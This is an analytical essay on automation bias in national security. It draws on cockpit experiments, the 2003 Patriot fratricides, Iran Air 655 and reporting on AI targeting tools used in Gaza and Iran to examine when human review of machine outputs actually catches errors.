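# Automation bias in national security and whether states trust their own AI too much

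## What is automation bias, and why does a human check not remove it?

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's output, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists began measuring it in the 1990s in simulated aircraft cockpits, using monitoring aids far simpler than today's AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, also finds evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and finds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result. The bias matters particularly to armed forces and intelligence services, whose software ranks targets, flags suspects and warns of attack. The usual reassurance is that a person checks the software's output before anyone acts.

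People who over-rely on a machine make errors of commission, when they act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates omission with the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver was watching a film. The study's example of commission is the shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003 by American crews operating the Patriot air-defence missile.

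### From the cockpit to the army

The aviation industry automated the cockpit largely to reduce human error. In the mid-1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center began to ask whether flight computers removed errors or replaced one kind with another. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

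Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though these contradicted gauges they knew to be correct, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the job tended to make more of these errors. Gullibility does not explain the errors very well, since the aided students guessed that the machine was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid also improved overall performance. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. A commander who looked only at the average would buy the system without noticing the new errors that came with it. The participants were undergraduates earning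 course credit, and their mistakes had no serious consequences, but Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found the bias.

Skitka also compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and found that a second crew member made no difference to commission or omission errors. Putting the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction made no difference either, and training that told people they must verify also had no effect. Only training that explained the two errors by name helped. It cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

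Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field much of its vocabulary. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, disuse as neglect of automation that would help, and abuse as designers and managers automating a function without regard for how that affects the people who work with it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) examined misuse and disuse for the US Army Research Laboratory in *A Framework of Automation Use*.

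Researchers had meanwhile been studying complacency, the poor monitoring of a machine by someone whose attention is elsewhere, as a separate subject. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two literatures together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency sets in when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for attention with the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias, too, affects experts and novices, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Training can still reduce it, since one form of training in Skitka's experiment cut commission errors by a third.

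### Trusting too little

People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants worked on forecasting problems, such as how well business students would do on their course, and then chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would decide their bonus. The model was more accurate than the humans in every study, and in one of the two tasks the humans' error was nearly twice as large. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though most of those who saw both the model and a human forecast had seen the model do better. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not put them off the human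 in the same way.

The same person can show both tendencies, because trust and reliance are different things. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with workload, time and self-confidence affecting whether one leads to the other. Skitka's students doubted the aid and followed it anyway. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Their examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how often a system is right in the conditions of use. Those conditions matter because a target recogniser that does well on a test range in clear weather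 may do much worse over a smoky city.

### What a reviewer adds

A decision-support system is software that ranks, flags or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system carries it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from a human on the loop, who monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. It rates approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest control, and says it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. American policy is looser than any of these arrangements and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) defends that wording and argues that a human in the loop gives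 a false sense of security.

Suppose a machine errs in 10% of cases. A reviewer with independent information catches 80% of those errors, leaving 2% of all cases wrong, but also mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct outputs, which adds another 1.8%. Review therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 3.8%. A deferential reviewer who catches only 10% of the errors and never overturns a correct output leaves 9% of cases wrong, even though the two arrangements look identical on an organisation chart.

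In general, if the machine errs at rate e, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, and overturns a share f of the correct outputs, then the share left wrong is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

and review does harm whenever (1 − e)f is larger than ec. That can happen with a perfectly conscientious reviewer, if the machine is good enough:

| Machine's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct outputs the reviewer overturns | Left wrong after review |
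|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 2.2% |

In the last row, adding the careful reviewer more than doubles the number of errors the machine would have made alone. Kahn gives a real example from the US Navy, which instructs pilots to keep both hands off the stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of machines in general is therefore no remedy, because they have to be sceptical in the right cases.

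The formula also overstates how many errors reviewers catch, because it treats the catch rate as a fixed trait of the person. Skitka's unaided students noticed 97% of the six critical events, but similar students whose automated aid gave no alert noticed roughly 60%. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a more recent experiment with a similar result. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten historical intensive-care cases. With the most accurate AI predictions, they did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse, even on routine cases that they had handled easily on their own. An armed force therefore cannot measure how well its analysts spot errors unaided and assume they will do as well when they can see the machine's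 answer.

Habit can lower the catch rate further. In Military Times in March 2026, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, recalled the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that often halted with obscure error messages and let the operator press a key to proceed. Operators did so dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the malfunctions were real, they pressed the key again, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. Dickerson concludes that the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. That is too strong on the arithmetic alone, since 9% wrong is still slightly better than 10%, but it becomes true if the reviewer's presence leads everyone else to drop their own precautions.

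### Rare threats and false alarms

Even if every operator were perfectly calibrated, military warning systems would still face the base-rate problem. When real threats are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones, because there are so many more harmless cases. Suppose that one in every 1,000 aircraft tracks on a radar screen is hostile, and that a detector flags 99% of hostile tracks and only 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 tracks, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the 1,098 alerts would be real.

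A machine can thus be "99% accurate" even though 91% of its alerts are false. Cazares (2015) argues in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, that this causes much of the friction between the people who build such systems and the people who use them. Her example is an air-cargo scanner that detects 90% of bombs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless items. If 1% of the cargo is dangerous, only 15% of the alarms are real. The developer is pleased with the detection and false-alarm rates, but the operator has to deal with mostly false alarms and may start to respond late or switch the scanner off. Parasuraman and Riley had already identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced them to designers who neglect the base rate. Cazares shows that a second, more discriminating scanner can help. When it checks every flagged item, 78%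 of the final alarms are real, though two more bombs in every hundred are missed. A human check does not bring this improvement if the person only glances at the first scanner's result and agrees.

The same arithmetic applies to people. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists imagined testing 10,000 government employees, including ten spies, with a lie detector more accurate than the evidence supports. If the test is set to catch eight of the spies, it also implicates 1,598 loyal employees. Reducing that number to 39 lets eight spies through. The committee warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. Dickerson's harsher verdict holds if they do.

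### What is different about military and intelligence work

Rarity also affects learning. Participants in the algorithm-aversion studies saw the right answer after each practice forecast, and they lost confidence in the model when they saw it make mistakes. An analyst who accepts a machine's judgment that a man is a militant may never find out whether it was true. Without that feedback, people have little reason to lose faith in a bad tool. This is an inference from civilian experiments, but the polygraph committee found a similar difficulty in practice, since field studies had major problems establishing who had really lied.

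Secrecy means fewer people might notice an error. The committee could not establish whether classified research existed on how to beat the polygraph. Time is often short, too. An air-defence crew may have only seconds, which leaves little time to consult a second source. Kahn and colleagues list time pressure, workload and stress among the conditions that can worsen automation bias or, in some cases, reduce it.

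Some errors are accidental, as when clouds are mistaken for missiles, but opponents cause others deliberately. An enemy builds decoys, and a spy backed by a capable service can train to pass the polygraph. The error rate in peacetime testing may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate in war, because the enemy looks for cases in which the machine fails. Deception also undermines the independence that the reviewer arithmetic assumes, since a decoy that fools the sensor may fool the officer looking at the sensor's picture.

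But the military also has an advantage over car makers. Kahn points out that training, doctrine and testing give armed forces more control over their users than any car maker has.

### Two claims

To test whether people in armed forces and intelligence services rely too much on machines, researchers can use Skitka's method of comparing what people do when the machine is wrong with what they do without it. Managers can also rely too much on machines they don't operate themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because its managers believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

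The other claim is that rival states show asymmetric trust, meaning that a state accepts its own AI as reliable on weaker evidence than it would demand of an adversary's comparable AI. This is much harder to test, because a defence ministry normally knows far more about its own systems than about a rival's, and may reasonably have more confidence in a system it has tested for years. A difference in trust counts as asymmetric only if it persists when the evidence is equal. Trust is also distinct from scrutiny, which is the testing, review and questioning a system gets before and during use. A government might examine its AI severely despite having great faith in it. It might also field a system it doubts, without examining it, because a rival is about to field one.

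Automation bias and favouritism towards one's own country's AI can occur separately. An officer might defer to whatever an AI puts on the screen, whichever country built it, while a ministry could favour its own AI even though its operators check everything. Better training and interfaces might help the officer but would do little about the ministry's double standard. That would call for outside review or for confidence-building measures, which are steps rival states take, such as notifying each other of incidents, to lower the risk of accidental war.

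## What caused the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

In March and April 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar. Three airmen died. Several official inquiries followed. The fullest American reports are secret, but the public ones allow a fairly close reconstruction. The common explanation, that the crews trusted the machine too much, is partly right, but both shootdowns also depended on failures that had little to do with trust in a computer, including a dead transponder and an order that did more than the officer who gave it intended.

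### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van. When the radar detects and follows an object, the software creates a track and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. The software uses the object's position, speed, flight path and electronic emissions, along with identification friend or foe (IFF). In IFF, the battery sends a coded challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the right reply. A missing reply counts as evidence of an enemy, though the transponder may simply have failed.

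The crew can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out and ranks threats, but a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless a person stops it. An operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is cluttered and many objects are friendly. In early studies, Hawley found the automatic logic "brittle", meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews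 in its guidance not to use that mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to fight Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home pleased with the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against routine use of the automatic mode, but by his own account it had no effect. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

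### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Both men in the aircraft died instantly. The defence news site Breaking Defense names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

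The crew had few ways to check whether the aircraft was friendly. Their equipment for sending the encrypted IFF challenge worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used simpler unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore could not see the wider air picture, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

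The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Sources disagree on how long the crew had to act. The board put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of how the Army had handled the human side of the system. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, though the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

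Accounts also differ over whether the crew or the system fired. Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode at the time. According to the British summary, the crew decided to launch and did so, and Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode. So the crew either approved a wrong output or failed to stop one.

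Automation bias explains part of this loss, but perhaps less than its fame suggests. Unlike Skitka's students, the Patriot crew had no reliable gauges to check the computer against. The symbol and the missing reply were all they could see, and both pointed to a missile. They did have some time, and they knew the sky was full of friendly aircraft. They made little use of either because, in the board's words, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Waiting was not obviously safe either, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar.

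The American and British findings differ in emphasis. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Five others concerned Patriot itself: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The remaining two were aircraft routing and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

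### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. The error that could have killed someone was the pilot's, and automation bias has no visible part in it, although the incident is sometimes counted as the third Patriot fratricide. Aircrew trusted Patriot much less than its operators did. Its radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. UPI (2003) reported after the death of Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, that he had named Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

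White died on 2 April. By then commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had put the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode. The batteries could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

White's F/A-18 was one of two flying near Karbala on the way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened next. One battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command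 centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The three posts' reports may have shared a cause, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic-missile trajectories, known as "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second radar may have helped cause the false track that it seemed to confirm.

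Hawley's account of the launch also differs from Central Command's. He says the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, found White's aircraft.

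Deference to the machine explains why so many people believed in a missile that did not exist. By Hawley's account, it does not explain the launch, because nobody at the command post had yet decided to shoot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The public findings do not settle whether the board was right, but if it was, the Patriot crew did have contradictory information, and automation bias explains more of White's death than of the Tornado crew's.

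### What the American inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. The panel found three shortfalls behind the fratricides. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the operating protocol was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not this war.

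In 30 days the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had to engage only nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. This created a base-rate problem, because with so many friendly flights even a tiny error rate could produce shootdowns. With about 60 batteries in the field, there were up to 2.5 million possible pairings of a friendly flight with a battery. If each pairing had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful shot, two or three shootdowns would have been expected. Patriot batteries shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but American crews fired in just 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

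That 18% led Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, to ask Hawley's laboratory for help in 2004. Vane was worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's 2007 report explains how that trust developed. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and operator training never covered it. Success in the Gulf War encouraged users to trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. The Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

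Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he places it at the end of a chain of causes that begins with the designers and with what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse of automation. He warns against blaming the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado, similarly objects that accident analysts tend to stop once they find an operator to blame.

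Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". American law and policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he found that in practice this could mean little more than having a person at the console. His view deserves attention because he had predicted this kind of failure in a 1992 paper, and a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation told him that he had foreseen everything that happened.

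Inadequate training doesn't fully explain the Tornado shootdown. A better-trained crew might have waited, but it would still have had the misleading symbol, the silent transponder and the missing radio links. Hawley also admits he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because humans are so bad at staying alert through long periods in which nothing happens. If no realistic amount of training is enough, the job is at least as much at fault as the crew's preparation for it.

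A later test also suggests that the problem persisted after 2003. In 2006 the Army tested a large software update intended to correct many of the deficiencies found in Iraq. Hawley reports that simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks and lost network connections, so the technology was still at fault. But the test crews had also missed their training objectives, and they repeated many of the human errors seen in 2003.

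### The Navy's version of the same machine

If training and doctrine matter so much, another service with similar technology and different habits should have different accidents. Kahn and colleagues make this comparison with Aegis, the air-defence system on many US Navy warships. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless a person intervenes. The organisations around them differ:

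| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual preference | Automatic engagement as the default | Decisions by people, even when the automation is on |
| Who identifies a track | In 2003, typically two people in a van | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| What training stressed | Rote drills and trust in the system | The system's possible faults and the operator's responsibility |

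Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army organised itself to favour the machine's decisions, while the Navy organised itself to favour people's. The Army seems to have seen merit in the Navy's approach. After 2003 it tested a new battalion command post modelled partly on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. According to Hawley, the reasoning was that two people in a van were no longer enough.

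The comparison is limited as evidence because it includes no accident rates and the two systems faced different conditions. A crew in the Kuwaiti desert had its radios still in transit, unlike a cruiser's crew. The Navy's scepticism also has less effect under pressure than it seems to. Under the 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues cite, sailors are to keep in mind that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and get aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. If there is no time for that, they are to assume that the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado too.

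More recently, in December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own strike group during operations against the Houthis in the Red Sea. The jet's crew ejected. A missile also passed within one or two plane-lengths of a second jet, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the strike group's aircraft carrier had been in the area for only ten days, and that the Houthis had answered American strikes with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Task & Purpose reports that the Navy's investigation called the shootdown preventable and found that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the sailors' grasp of events, which sounds more like overload than deference to the system.

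### Iran Air 655

The Navy's worst Aegis accident happened much earlier, on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when a civilian airliner, Iran Air flight 655, appeared on its radar. The crew had reason to be nervous, because an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had suggested that an attack was likely that weekend. They mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles about four minutes after it first appeared, killing all 290 people on board.

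The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. Its altitude readings showed the plane climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis had identified the plane as a civilian aircraft. They present the case as an example of harm caused by bias against automation.

That label doesn't fit the Vincennes very well, because nobody on board seems to have looked at the right answer and decided the computer was wrong. Investigators at first attributed the mistake to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread evidence that doesn't fit. Later studies gave more weight to information overload and poor displays. The Aegis screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes taken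 at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad, during a battle.

Another possibility is that the data misled the crew. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one that another ship had entered, then assigned the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the old number would then have received correct data about the wrong plane, which was descending. No alert warned the crew of the change. If so, the crew did rely too much on the automation in one small respect, because they assumed that the number still referred to the same plane as it had a few moments before.

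On any of these readings, Iran Air 655 was a different kind of failure from the Tornado shootdown. Human review failed to catch a wrong output in the Tornado's case, whereas on the Vincennes largely correct information was lost during human review. If the crew had deferred to the accurate altitude data, they would have had good reason to hold fire. Having more people review sensor data before a missile is fired, as the Navy did, can catch a machine's mistakes, but it also creates more opportunities for human error.

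### Did the accidents begin with the contractors?

In *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*), Ding (2024) argues that the causes began before the decisions of crews and commanders, with how the Pentagon bought software. It usually used the waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements at the outset, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users get a proper say only in the final tests, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways: interfaces turn out to be confusing, developers fail to anticipate how people will use the system, and faults found in testing stay in because it is too late to remove them.

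Patriot's history includes examples of each. Hawley told Ding that one early interface was so sensitive that an insect could land on it and change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because of a software timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Operational tests before 2003 had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

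The argument also fits the Vincennes well. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he pushed for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. He says the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of a single meeting of a few hours. Government auditors later found that crews in Aegis trials could often guess the direction and timing of the test threats.

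This is a serious alternative to automation bias because it explains why the machine was wrong in the first place, which automation bias cannot. It also corrects the habit of explaining each accident only by the actions of the few people on duty. Ding points out that the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

However, it is too strong as an account of the root cause. Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot crews would have made much difference, because the faulty IFF left them so little time and information. The British board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a better air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise it. Several of the failures the board found, such as the codes missing from the battery and the communications equipment that had not arrived, had nothing to do with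 software procurement.

The choice of cases is also a weakness. Ding examines three accidents, the third being the destroyer USS John S. McCain's collision with a tanker in 2017, and traces each to waterfall development. He contrasts them with planning software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift. An Air Force team built it with constant feedback from users and fixed it within hours when it struggled with the number of flights. He acknowledges that this was only one mission and that a mistake in it would have been less deadly. But the waterfall model was the Pentagon's normal way of buying software, so many systems that never killed anyone by mistake must also have been built with it. Without those in the comparison, it is hard to say how much the method raises the risk. The method also cannot explain why Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications while the Vincennes crew misread accurate altitudes,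 since contractors built both systems the same way.

The history of Patriot's misclassification problem shows how the two explanations fit together. Feedback from users came too late for an easy redesign, as Ding's theory predicts. But the tests had still revealed the problem, and knowing about it might have made a crew hesitate over the symbol on its screen. The Army could have told crews about it without changing any software.

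## Have soldiers deferred to AI targeting tools in Gaza and Iran?

The targeting software that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used in Iran produces lists of people and places to attack, often well before anyone fires. Reviewers ought to have time to catch its mistakes, unlike a Patriot crew, which may have a minute or less to judge one symbol on a screen. Anonymous insiders from both countries have told journalists that reviewers trusted the recommendations too readily. Their accounts are plausible, but neither government has published the records that would confirm them. Deference to software only partly explains the better-documented case, an American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. The underlying mistake was in an old database entry, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that such entries were out of date.

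### How a targeting tool works

The Pentagon's main tool is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir. Such a system first gathers more data than people could read. Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (The National, March 2026) lists satellite feeds, hundreds of hours of drone footage and decades of archived intelligence.

The software then turns the data into candidate targets. To find people, it can score each person by how closely their phone use, contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters. Officials choose a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a candidate. To find places, the software can match an object in an image, or a set of coordinates, to an entry in a database of military sites. It ranks the candidates and may suggest a weapon for each. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who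 said Maven helped with both tasks in that war. An officer approves or rejects each candidate, a unit carries out the strike, and analysts then assess what it hit.

This process can fail because the model is wrong, as when it gives a taxi driver a high score because he and a militant phone the same people. It can also fail because the data is old, as when the software correctly matches a building to a description that is ten years out of date. The first problem calls for a better model, and the second for newer data, such as recent satellite images. A reviewer might still catch either mistake, but only with enough time and access to something other than the data that misled the software.

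### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI in the Gaza war. They described a system called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. A separate system, Gospel, marks buildings.

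According to these officers, the army authorised wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that about 90% had a link to a militant group. From then on, the officers said, they did not have to find out why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of the personnel as a "rubber stamp".

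At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking that the target is a man would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if the software had confused him with another man of the same name.

A model does not have to be bad to have an error rate of 10%. About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza, and most of them were not militants. If Lavender scored nearly all of them and wrongly listed 3,700, it was right about more than 99.8% of the people who were not militants. This is the base-rate problem again, but here a false alarm can lead to an air strike on someone's home. The error rate also depends on the threshold. Officials who want more targets can lower it, but the extra names will be weaker matches, and a sample taken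 at the old threshold will no longer show how many names are wrong.

Automation bias describes only part of this. Skitka's students followed a wrong instruction with a correct gauge in front of them, whereas Lavender's reviewers say they were allowed not to check the evidence that could have revealed an error. Their superiors had measured the error rate and decided to accept it. One officer told the magazine that "mistakes were treated statistically." Teaching officers to be more sceptical would do little to change a decision made by their superiors.

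Keating suggests that Lavender's errors contributed to the high number of civilian deaths. That is likely, but nobody outside the Israeli military can say how much they contributed. The officers also told +972 that the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under that rule, many civilians would have died even if every name on the list had been correct.

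The Israeli military rejected this account in a 2024 statement to the Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this disagreement may be about wording, since software that cross-references sources on suspected militants could easily produce something that officers use as a list. The dispute over independent examination is about facts, though both accounts could be true. The military's directives may have required it, as the military says, even if it shrank to a few seconds in practice, as the officers say.

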